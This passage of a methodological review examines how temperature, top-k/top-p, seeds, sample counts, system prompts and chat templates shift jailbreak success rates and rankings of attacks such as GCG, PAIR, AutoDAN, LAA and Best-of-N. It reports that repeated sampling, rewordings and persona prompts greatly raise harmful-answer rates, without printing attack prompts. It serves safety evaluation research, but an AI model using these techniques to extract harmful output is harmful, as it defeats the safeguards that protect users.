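### Why a majority vote is the wrong target

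Larsen also tested how many answers an evaluator needs per request, treating the most common label among all 20 answers as correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched that label 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three answers per request.

The 92.5% is another estimate of the stability index (SSI), since a randomly picked answer matches the most common label with a probability equal to the SSI. It differs from the 0.944 in the table because another judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers for this calculation. When the temperature was fixed and the majority label across five seeds was treated as the truth, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. The high figure at temperature 0 means that greedy runs resemble one another, but it doesn't show whether they resemble the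 sampled answers that users get.

A majority label describes what a model usually does, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one harmful answer. If a request has a 20% chance of success, the majority of 20 answers will almost certainly be refusals, but the chance of at least one success is 99%. An evaluator who collects one answer has a 20% chance of recording the weakness. Taking a majority vote over three answers lowers that chance to 10%, while counting any success among the three raises it to 49%.

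The request with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones is a real case of the same problem. Its majority label is "partial", but the model complied 40% of the time.

The revised paper estimates how many tries a persistent attacker would need. Of the 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, 454 produced at least one compliant answer, and among these the median expected number of tries was two. Larsen concludes that instability lets attackers exploit even requests that models usually refuse. The median supports this only weakly, because it means that half of these 454 combinations complied at least half the time. The calculation also misses most requests that would succeed once in a thousand tries, because 20 answers will rarely include a success.

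### Which way temperature moves the score

Llama 3.1 8B gave the smallest share of compliant answers at the highest temperature, 1. The share there was 3.0%, compared with 5.9% over all four temperatures, which implies an average of about 6.9% at the other three. The number of flips went up, so the model's answers became less predictable as they became less compliant.

Larsen suggests that answers at temperature 1 were less coherent and failed to engage with the request. That may be right, though the study did not test it. A higher temperature can also lower compliance without any loss of coherence. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer, and the model's score for the refusing opening is higher by $d$. The softmax then gives a success probability of

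$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{d/t}}.$$

With $d = 2$, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increases $p$ from 2% to 12%. With $d = -2$, the same change reduces $p$ from 98% to 88%. A higher temperature moves $p$ towards 50% for every request, so the average can rise or fall depending on which requests are in the test. In this two-opening model, though, raising the temperature can never cut the average by half or more, because a request that usually gets a harmful answer still gets one more than half the time at any temperature, and every other request gets one at least as often as before. Llama's average fell by more than half. Lost coherence or a shift from compliant to partial answers could account for the difference. The most unstable requests in the study were mostly for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which Llama sometimes supplied only in part.

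Most other experiments found that scores rise with temperature, but by very different amounts. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), the ASR rose for most models between temperatures 0 and 1. The paper describes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as "markedly temperature-fragile", but that model's ASR only rose from 87.4% to 90.1%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two models after a new kind of safety training, and on one benchmark their ASR rose steeply above temperature 0.8.

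*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports the largest change, with an attack called LAA succeeding on 2% of requests at temperature 0 and 20% at temperature 1. A hypothetical rival that scored 10% at both temperatures would rank above LAA at temperature 0 and below it at temperature 1. The original LAA experiments used a temperature of 1, while those for two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, used 0 and 0.7, so comparing the three published scores also means comparing results at different temperatures.

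That study mainly tested whether taking on different personas makes a model easier to jailbreak. Under LAA, the personas' scores were furthest apart at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose, while under AutoDAN they started close together and diverged. A researcher who tested only one temperature could therefore conclude that personas matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the attack.

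The number of answers per request also matters. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports preliminary results for plain harmful requests, with up to 1,000 answers each. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success.

| Answers per request | Llama 3.1 8B, $t = 0.7$ | Llama 3.1 8B, $t = 1$ | Gemma 3 1B, $t = 0.7$ | Gemma 3 1B, $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
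| 1 | 12% | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| 100 | 44% | 56% | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 71% | 45% | 51% |

Greedy decoding gave 16% for Llama and 8% for Gemma, slightly more than a single sampled answer at either temperature. With one answer per request, greedy decoding therefore looks like the riskiest setting, and the two sampling temperatures look the same. With 100 answers or more, temperature 1 is clearly riskier than 0.7. This roughly matches the two-opening model, in which a higher temperature raises the smallest success probabilities by the largest factor, and small probabilities only show up after many attempts. The effect has a limit, because answers became less coherent at higher temperatures.

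### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p both remove unlikely tokens, but top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, even when the model is almost certain to refuse. In the earlier example, top-p with $p = 0.9$ removed "Sure", but top-k with $k = 3$ would keep it.

A research group compared top-p and top-k sampling in 2025 using 128 harmful requests and a program that searches through a model's possible answers for harmful ones, including some that ordinary sampling would rarely produce. With Llama 3.1 8B's default settings, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6, the program found a harmful answer to 24% of the requests, with ten minutes allowed for each. With top-k, it found harmful answers to more than 90%, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20.

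These percentages show how often the program can find a harmful answer, not how often an attack succeeds, and a user might have to ask thousands of times to see that answer. Top-k allows many unlikely answers, but a single sample seldom produces one. This probably explains why the reasoning-model experiments, which used ordinary sampling, found that top-k and top-p both had a milder effect than temperature.

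The group also ranked eight models by the share of requests for which the program found a harmful answer. Each model ran with its own default settings, such as a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6 for Vicuna, or a temperature of 1 and a top-k of 64 for Gemma 3. This compares models fairly as people normally use them, but it can't separate the effects of a model's training from those of its settings. The comparison of top-k with top-p covered only Llama 3.1 8B, so it gives no evidence about whether switching between them would change the ranking.

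### Repeating whole attacks

Monteuuis and colleagues repeated whole attacks, not just the answers. They used Best-of-N, PAIR, a branching version of PAIR called TAP, and Crescendo, which works up to a harmful request over several turns. The targets were five open-weight models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and models of about 1 billion parameters from Google and IBM. Two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting unsafe text, acted as judges. The researchers ran each condition with five seeds, set the target model's temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1, and also varied the judge's temperature.

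The target model's temperature can affect results both during the search for an attack prompt and when the evaluator tests the finished prompt. Changing it during the search made no difference except with the largest model, where the attack success rate changed by at most 18 points. Changing it during testing also shifted the success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. The ranking of the four attacks stayed the same.

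Temperature had a weak effect during the search, possibly because Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 altered prompts per request and stopped when one succeeded. If a lower temperature makes success rarer, the attack can make up for it by trying more prompts, and the final ASR will look the same although the attack took longer.

Changing the seed mostly moved the ASR by 20 points or less, with one case of 50 points. How much of this could be chance depends on the number of requests. With 1,000 requests, the number the paper's appendix uses for its confidence intervals, chance alone should give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points between seeds, so a 20-point swing would need another cause. With ten requests, the standard deviation could be as high as 16 points, and five seeds would often span 20 points or more by chance.

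The published figures look more like they came from ten requests. The swings of 20 and 50 points are multiples of ten, and the differences in the paper's summary of its other settings are all even numbers, as ten requests and five seeds would produce. If this inference from the pattern is correct, a swing of 20 points means that the verdicts on two requests changed, and the experiment can't show whether attacks are unusually sensitive to the seed.

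A small set of requests also weakens the finding about order. Four attacks whose scores are far apart will keep their order in a noisy test, but the test can't reliably rank two attacks that differ by five points. The result suggests that large differences between these attacks are stable, but it doesn't cover the order of models.

### Seeds in training

A seed can also affect the model itself. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and the seed determines random choices in that process, such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets of instructions and answers. It trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.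 It then tested the models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 requests that a model should refuse.

In the most extreme case, five Llama models that differed only in their training seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Sampling alone would typically spread the scores of five identical models over less than five points, so some of the nine-point spread is probably a real difference between the models. Luck may have exaggerated the spread, though, because it is the largest among many comparisons.

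Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each at temperature 0.7. The scores varied more after fine-tuning than before, and they thought the variation was large enough to affect how a researcher would interpret the results. This fits the formula for the standard deviation, because a model that refuses nearly everything has few borderline requests, and fine-tuning creates more of them.

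A higher temperature raised the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models at every stage of training, but it had no visible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges across training seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one fine-tuned model could have found that a higher temperature lowered the score. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than temperature, and in every combination the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the original.

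### When the order holds

The ranking of models or attacks stayed the same in these experiments wherever the gaps were large. Fraser and colleagues found the original model safer than its fine-tuned versions at both temperatures. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher ASR than Gemma 3 1B at every temperature and every number of answers, and both had much higher ASRs than a version of Llama 3 8B with a special training defence.

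The seed can change the order of models whose scores are close. In Larsen's table, Llama 3.1 8B refuses only 0.8 points more often than Gemma 3. If a tenth of the verdicts change from run to run, a comparison based on one answer per request would put these two in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging 20 answers per request nearly removes this risk for the same 876 requests. Qwen 3 is more than 11 points away from the other models, so a different seed would practically never change its rank.

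Sampling more answers can correct for an unlucky seed, but not for a temperature that affects one attack or model more than another. LAA's rise from 2% to 20% would remain however many times the evaluator repeated the test at each temperature. A ranking of attacks that includes LAA therefore can't be assumed to hold at temperatures the evaluator hasn't tested. The evidence for stable rankings also comes from only four attacks and a few small models, which is too little to assume that temperature won't change the order for others.

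## One answer against many: experiments with repeated sampling

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that they could jailbreak open-weight chat models without disguising the request. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, they sent each harmful request in its original wording under 49 different settings of temperature, top-k and top-p. On Llama 2 13B Chat, this succeeded for 89% of the requests. A well-known rival attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded for 31%. GCG is a program that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters to append to the request. (The "greedy" in its name refers to this search and has nothing to do with greedy decoding.)

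Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% success rate for changing the decoding settings and the 31% for GCG, a more sophisticated search, were based on different numbers of responses per request. Huang and colleagues had sampled eight responses under each of the 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge labelled that one. GCG ran for 500 steps per request, after which the model gave a single response to the final prompt. The 89% is therefore roughly an ASR@392 and the 31% an ASR@1.

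With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. GCG may still be the weaker attack, but these figures can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG generates while producing its final one, which would give both methods the same number of responses.

### The same settings with equal numbers of responses

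The original experiment changed the settings and the number of attempts together. To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues reran it on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, because Huang and colleagues had stopped at 1.

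For the 13B model, the success rate of single responses stayed near 20% under almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. The 7B model's single-response success rate rose more clearly with temperature. The rerun partly contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that certain settings make a model more vulnerable even to a single attempt.

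The average stayed flat even though the success probabilities of individual requests changed a lot. As the temperature rose, the probability fell for many requests and rose slightly from almost zero for others. A hypothetical set of 100 requests shows how this can leave one score unchanged and greatly change the other.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of 20 easy requests | 100% | 80% |
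| Success probability of 80 hard requests | 0% | 5% |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 94% |

With a single attempt, the lower success rate on easy requests cancels out the higher rate on hard ones, so the average stays the same. With 49 attempts, the loss on easy requests no longer matters, because a request with an 80% success probability per attempt still almost always succeeds at least once. Most of the hard requests now succeed too. The two-opening model, in which a higher temperature moves every probability towards 50%, would produce the same kind of pattern.

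Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings alone don't raise the ASR, and that the increase comes from combining settings that make responses more random with many samples. This slightly understates the effect of the settings, because a higher temperature still raised the ASR when the number of responses was fixed at 49 per request. A higher temperature therefore makes the model easier to jailbreak for anyone who keeps asking, although an evaluator who draws one response per request would hardly notice the difference.

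Huang and colleagues had used a scoring program to pick one response for the judge. In the rerun, judging all the responses instead gave only modestly higher scores, so the selection step doesn't explain much of the 89%.

### Fifty plain requests as a baseline

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu et al., 2024) compared 17 attacks on eight models, with undisguised requests as the baseline. Each attack had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models tested, the baseline had a 31% success rate.

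Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model the same 160 requests 50 times each at temperature 2, without disguising them. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts succeeded. The best attack in the original comparison, LAA, had scored 88% on this model, and most others had scored below 60%.

The comparison between 83% and 88% is loose because the two groups used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses, but judges can disagree widely about repeated samples. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 50 plain requests from the same model, the ASR was 100% with a keyword rule and 50% with a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions.

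Many of the 160 requests also weren't clearly harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, and judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A helpful answer about dating apps counts as a success for the baseline and for every attack, even though it isn't a failure of safety training. Such requests raise all the scores and bring them closer together.

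An attack that gets 50 attempts needs to be compared with sending the undisguised request 50 times. If the attack doesn't succeed more often, its disguise adds nothing beyond the effect of repetition.

### Five attacks with one answer and with fifty

Evaluators can also combine an attack with repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports experiments with this approach on four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers, and a version of Llama 2 7B further trained to return to refusing after it starts to comply. The researchers ran five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests, saved the prompt from every step, and sampled responses at temperature 0.7. They counted a response as a success if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5. The baseline was the usual procedure of generating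 a single greedy response after the attack finished.

Under the GCG attack, Gemma's ASR rose from 20% with one answer per request to 87% with fifty, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 37% to 79%. Gemma therefore looks much safer than Llama when an evaluator collects one answer per request, but slightly less safe when they collect fifty. The paper's overview of all five attacks gives somewhat different GCG scores, but they show the same reversal.

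| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, 1 answer | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 answer | Gemma 3 1B, 50 answers | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |

The ranking of the two models reverses between one answer and fifty only under GCG. REINFORCE-GCG, a variant that uses a judge's feedback during the search, scores the same on both models with one answer and higher on Gemma with fifty. Llama is less safe at both numbers of answers under BEAST, which also appends text to the request, while Gemma is less safe at both under PAIR. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten templates, succeeds on nearly every request to either model within fifty answers. In the same paper's temperature experiments, Llama had the higher score on plain requests at every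 number of answers. It would therefore be too broad to conclude that repeated sampling makes Gemma the less safe model, even ignoring the chance variation that comes with only 100 requests.

The order of the attacks is steadier. Against each of these two models, the five attacks rank the same with fifty answers as with one, although every score rises a lot. But in the SABER experiments, the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini swapped places within 15 attempts, so evaluators can't assume the order will stay the same.

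The researchers attribute the GCG reversal to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe responses, which makes it resemble the hypothetical model B. A rough calculation suggests that the order changes at about a dozen answers per request, if each model's success probabilities follow a Beta distribution and the one-answer scores of 20% and 37% are close to the average probabilities.

The tables give the number of answers but don't show whether the one-answer scores are greedy or sampled. An appendix on judge errors treats these scores as the greedy baseline, which fits the description of the experiment. The reversal therefore seems to come from comparing one greedy answer with fifty sampled ones, so both the decoding method and the number of answers change.

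Nearly all of the increase must come from the number of answers. Across all the experiments, greedy answers succeeded 16.4% of the time and individual sampled answers 14.1%. If the two methods were equally risky, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so greedy decoding may be slightly more likely to produce a harmful answer. The gap could be larger for a single model, but an average gap of about two points can hardly account for a rise from 20% to 87%. An evaluator who tested one sampled answer instead of the greedy answer would have underestimated a persistent attacker's success about as badly.

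### Sampling as a substitute for searching

Sampling extra responses takes little computation compared with running an elaborate attack. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, one step of GCG took as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens, so a full run of 250 steps took as much as about 23,000 responses. Sending each plain request to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times took less than a twentieth of that computation and reached an ASR of 65%, compared with 37% for GCG with one greedy answer. The 65% figure lies between the paper's separate results for temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

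When Llama 3.1 8B answered each plain request 1,000 times, the ASR peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the answers lost coherence. At low temperatures, the model mostly repeated the same refusals. This is another reason to be careful with the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured at temperature 2, although their result came from an older model and a different judge.

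The researchers also tested whether the attacks' prompts improved as the search went on. They sampled 50 responses to the prompt from each step and compared the results with those for the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved their prompts. The other attacks' later prompts were mostly no better than their first, so much of their apparent progress could come from having more chances to get a harmful response. It also made little difference whether the responses all came from the final prompt or from prompts throughout the search.

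This matters for rankings of attacks because an attack's published score partly reflects how many responses it collects, and that number varies widely. GCG normally ends with one response per request, PAIR can collect up to 90, and Best-of-N up to 10,000.

### Ten thousand altered copies

The Best-of-N attack sends randomly altered copies of a request rather than searching for a good prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran it on commercial and open-weight models at temperature 1, using 159 HarmBench requests and up to 10,000 copies of each. They reviewed the flagged responses by hand, so their scores depend less on an automatic judge than most others do.

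A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending altered copies of the request raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. On GPT-4o, the ASR was 50% after 100 attempts, which cost about $9 in total, and 89% after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues fitted these curves with the formula

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that still fail, so the formula describes almost the same power law as the one for failures. The two Claude scores imply a $b$ of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the left side by nearly half, and extending the curve to 100,000 attempts gives an ASR of about 88%.

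Nobody ran that many attempts, but Hughes and colleagues tested predictions over a shorter range. For text requests, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts missed the scores at 10,000 by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest scores. This would happen if the exponent grows with the number of attempts, as *Escaping Alignment* found in smaller open-weight models.

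Best-of-N varies both the prompt and the response. To measure how much the altered wording contributes, Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1. On the strongest model from each of three companies, sending 500 altered copies produced scores between 24% and 68%, 3.5 to 22 times as high as plain repetition. This implies that plain repetition scored between about 3% and 19%. At temperature 0, repeating a plain request 500 times raised the score very little.

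Greedy decoding did not stop the attack with altered copies, however. When Hughes and colleagues ran all 10,000 attempts at temperature 0, the ASR on text models fell by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Even if a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, small changes to the prompt can still produce different answers. Testing a single greedy answer therefore understates the risk if users can change their wording, even for a chatbot that uses greedy decoding.

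The successful prompts were also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent them another 100 times at temperature 1. They worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who tries a published prompt only once may well see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the developer has fixed the weakness.

Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on the others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each needed, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order. Between the model with circuit breakers and the others, it was only 0.3 to 0.5. A different choice of requests would probably raise or lower the scores of most of these models together, but it could change the rank of a model with an unusual defence.

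### How much a greedy test misses

The most direct comparison of greedy decoding with repeated sampling comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plain requests from the StrongREJECT collection to five open-weight models. For each request, each model gave one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. An answer counted as harmful if a trained judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

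| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The scores rise by a factor of 6 to 60, though with so many answers per request, even very rare judge errors could add to the totals. The order hardly changes between the two columns. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 tie under greedy decoding, and no other pair changes places. These two did swap places as the number of samples grew, with Llama giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 in small samples and to more after 1,000.

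The greedy test is much worse at showing how far apart the models are. Qwen2.5 failed on five requests and Phi-4 on three, a difference an evaluator would rightly dismiss as noise. After 10,000 samples, they are almost 37 points apart.

The size of the underestimate also depends on the requests and the judge. The temperature experiments in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* used HarmBench requests and a lower threshold for success. In those experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's score was only about four times as high with 1,000 samples at temperature 1 as with one greedy answer. The factor in the table is 46, although both experiments ended with scores above 70%. Evaluators therefore can't correct greedy scores by multiplying them by a general factor.

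### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

Collecting 10,000 answers to 313 requests means generating more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and then corrected for the alteration. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the copy's answers to a request, the estimated success probability is

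$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give that answer, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the copy is 50 times as likely to give as the original counts as one fiftieth of a success. On average, the correction gives the right value for the original model.

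The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues then used it to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary, undisguised rewordings of each of 309 requests. Some rewordings changed the success probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the success probability on Phi-4 was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. Ten thousand samples of the original would almost certainly have missed this weakness, but a user who tried a few phrasings might have found it. This sensitivity to wording may also explain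 why altered copies did so much better than plain repetition in the Best-of-N experiments.

The estimates can also help predict how a model will respond to requests that an evaluator hasn't tested. If a share $s$ of requests has a success probability above some threshold, the chance that $n$ new requests include at least one such request is $1-(1-s)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $s$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately. Both sets came from the same collection, so this result doesn't show that the method would work for requests from real users.

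### Newer models and untested ones

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, examined three newer open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, they found the 100 most likely first tokens of the reply. They then made the model begin with each of these tokens in turn and sampled 100 continuations.

For some plain requests, the most likely first token never led to a harmful answer. For 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen 3.8, at least one other first token led to a harmful answer at least half the time. A safe greedy answer is therefore poor evidence that replies with other first tokens would also be safe.

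But ordinary sampling would hardly ever pick some of these tokens. For plain requests to Gemma 4, an average of 14% of answers were harmful when all 100 first tokens counted equally, but only 3.5% were when Zhou and Wang weighted each token by how often the model would use it. The 14% average reflects what the model could produce after an unusual start, so 3.5% is closer to what a user would see on a single try.

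Many important kinds of model lack a comparable test of one greedy answer against thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and conversations with several turns. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* mostly covers models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although extra sampling also strengthened two attacks on Llama 3.1 70B. Hughes and colleagues tested commercial models from 2024 and stopped plain repetition at 500 attempts.

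These results are hard to extrapolate to models with stronger safety training. Olmo 3, the safest of the five models that Angell and colleagues compared, had the smallest increase in percentage points but the largest relative increase. A safer model might therefore have a much lower score after thousands of attempts, but a greedy score that understates that risk by an even larger factor.

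## Experiments that change the system prompt or the chat template

A new seed gives another draw from the same probabilities. A new system prompt or chat template changes the probabilities themselves, because the model computes each token from everything that comes before it. The success probability of request $i$ therefore depends on the settings $s$, and the expected score for single samples is

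$$\theta(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(s).$$

If an evaluator collects $k$ answers per request, the sampling error in the estimate of $\theta(s)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, but the difference between $\theta(s)$ and $\theta(s')$ stays the same. Suppose a model's true score is 10% without a system prompt and 30% with a particular one. An evaluator who collects ten thousand answers per request without the prompt will estimate the 10% very precisely but learn nothing about the 30%.

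*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats one small model, Gemma 3 4B, as 100 different models, each with its own system prompt. The prompts imitate real uses, such as setting a tone or restricting the assistant to one subject. An evaluator can average over prompts like these by testing more of them, but not by sampling more answers to a single prompt.

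### One attack under six setups

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B under six setups, using the first 100 HarmBench requests and 250 search steps per request. They judged one greedy answer to each step's prompt and counted a request as jailbroken if any answer succeeded, so the scores allow up to 250 attempts per request.

The reference setup used Meta's recommended chat template, 16-bit weights, and a strict filter on the tokens the search could use. Without a filter, GCG can pick control markers or token sequences that no typed text would produce.

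| Change from the reference setup | ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | +8 |
| The standard GCG token filter | 78% | +1 |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% | −4 |
| Weights stored as 8-bit numbers | 71% | −6 |
| No system message | 47% | −30 |

Each row makes one change to the 77% setup, so its difference from 77% estimates the effect of that change. The difference between two changed rows reflects both changes. The paper's text gives the effect of 8-bit weights as 14 points, the gap between 71% and 85%, but those two setups also have different templates. The table's estimate for the weights alone is 6 points, the gap between 71% and 77%.

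Some of these differences could be due to chance. GCG is a random search, and with 100 requests and scores near 80%, the difference between two runs of the same setup could have a standard deviation of up to about six points. The table gives only one score per setup, so the four smaller differences are weak evidence of a real effect, but the 30-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The model looked much safer with no system message, which is surprising because system prompts often contain safety instructions, and removing them might be expected to make a model easier to jailbreak. GCG ran a new search under each setup, so the model may have resisted better or the search may have worked less well, and the scores don't show which. Either way, an evaluator who left out the system message would have reported a much lower ASR than the recommended setup gives.

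Beyer and colleagues also found an easily overlooked error in attacks on Llama 2 7B. The model starts every reply with a whitespace token, which disappears when software converts the tokens back into text. GCG searches for a prompt that makes a chosen opening likely. If that opening lacks the whitespace token, GCG optimizes for an opening the model would never naturally produce. After 250 steps, GCG had succeeded on 91% of the requests with the token included and 63% without it.

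A rival attack with a score of 75% would rank below GCG in the first case and above it in the second. The error could also change how models rank, since it only affects those that begin their replies this way. Neither drawing more samples nor reading the answers would reveal it.

### Personas and job descriptions

If an attack searches for a new prompt under each setup, its score depends on both the search and the model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* avoids this by preparing each attack prompt once, without a persona, and then sending the same prompt to the model under different system prompts. Five of the system prompts describe a persona, one for each of the Big Five personality traits, and none of the five mentions safety. The persona for openness describes someone imaginative who loves the arts.

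The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 50 requests from AdvBench and three attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA, which uses the model's token probabilities to guide its search. They used greedy decoding and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 scored it ten out of ten. Requests without an attack never succeeded under any persona. With LAA, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
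|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The largest increase is on Llama 2 7B, whose score rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious persona, even though that prompt describes someone disciplined and cautious. The same persona changed this model's score by at most two points under the other two attacks. Personas can also make a model much safer, as when the agreeable one cut Llama 3.1 8B's score under AutoDAN from 54% to 2%.

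The paper emphasizes that at least one persona raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but chance alone would produce a similar count. If the default and the five personas were interchangeable, at least one persona would be expected to beat the default five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. Many of the increases are also only one or two requests out of 50. The evidence for a real effect is the seven combinations in which the ASR rose by ten points or more.

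The order of the models is steadier than their scores. In every column of the table, the two Llama 2 models have the lowest scores, the two Llama 3 models come next, and the other three have the highest. Models switch places only within these groups, but some of the reversals are large. For example, Llama 2 7B looks safer than the 13B version by default but far less safe with the conscientious persona.

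Rankings of attacks can reverse too. On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN is the strongest attack by default, with a 16% success rate, and LAA is the weakest, with 2%. With the conscientious persona, LAA rises to 58% while AutoDAN stays at 16%.

Few real assistants have a Big Five personality, so the researchers also tried 15 prompts that users had shared online, which assign roles such as English tutor or data analyst. They chose the prompts at random from 51 that met their criteria and used them with LAA on the two Llama 2 models.

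| System prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
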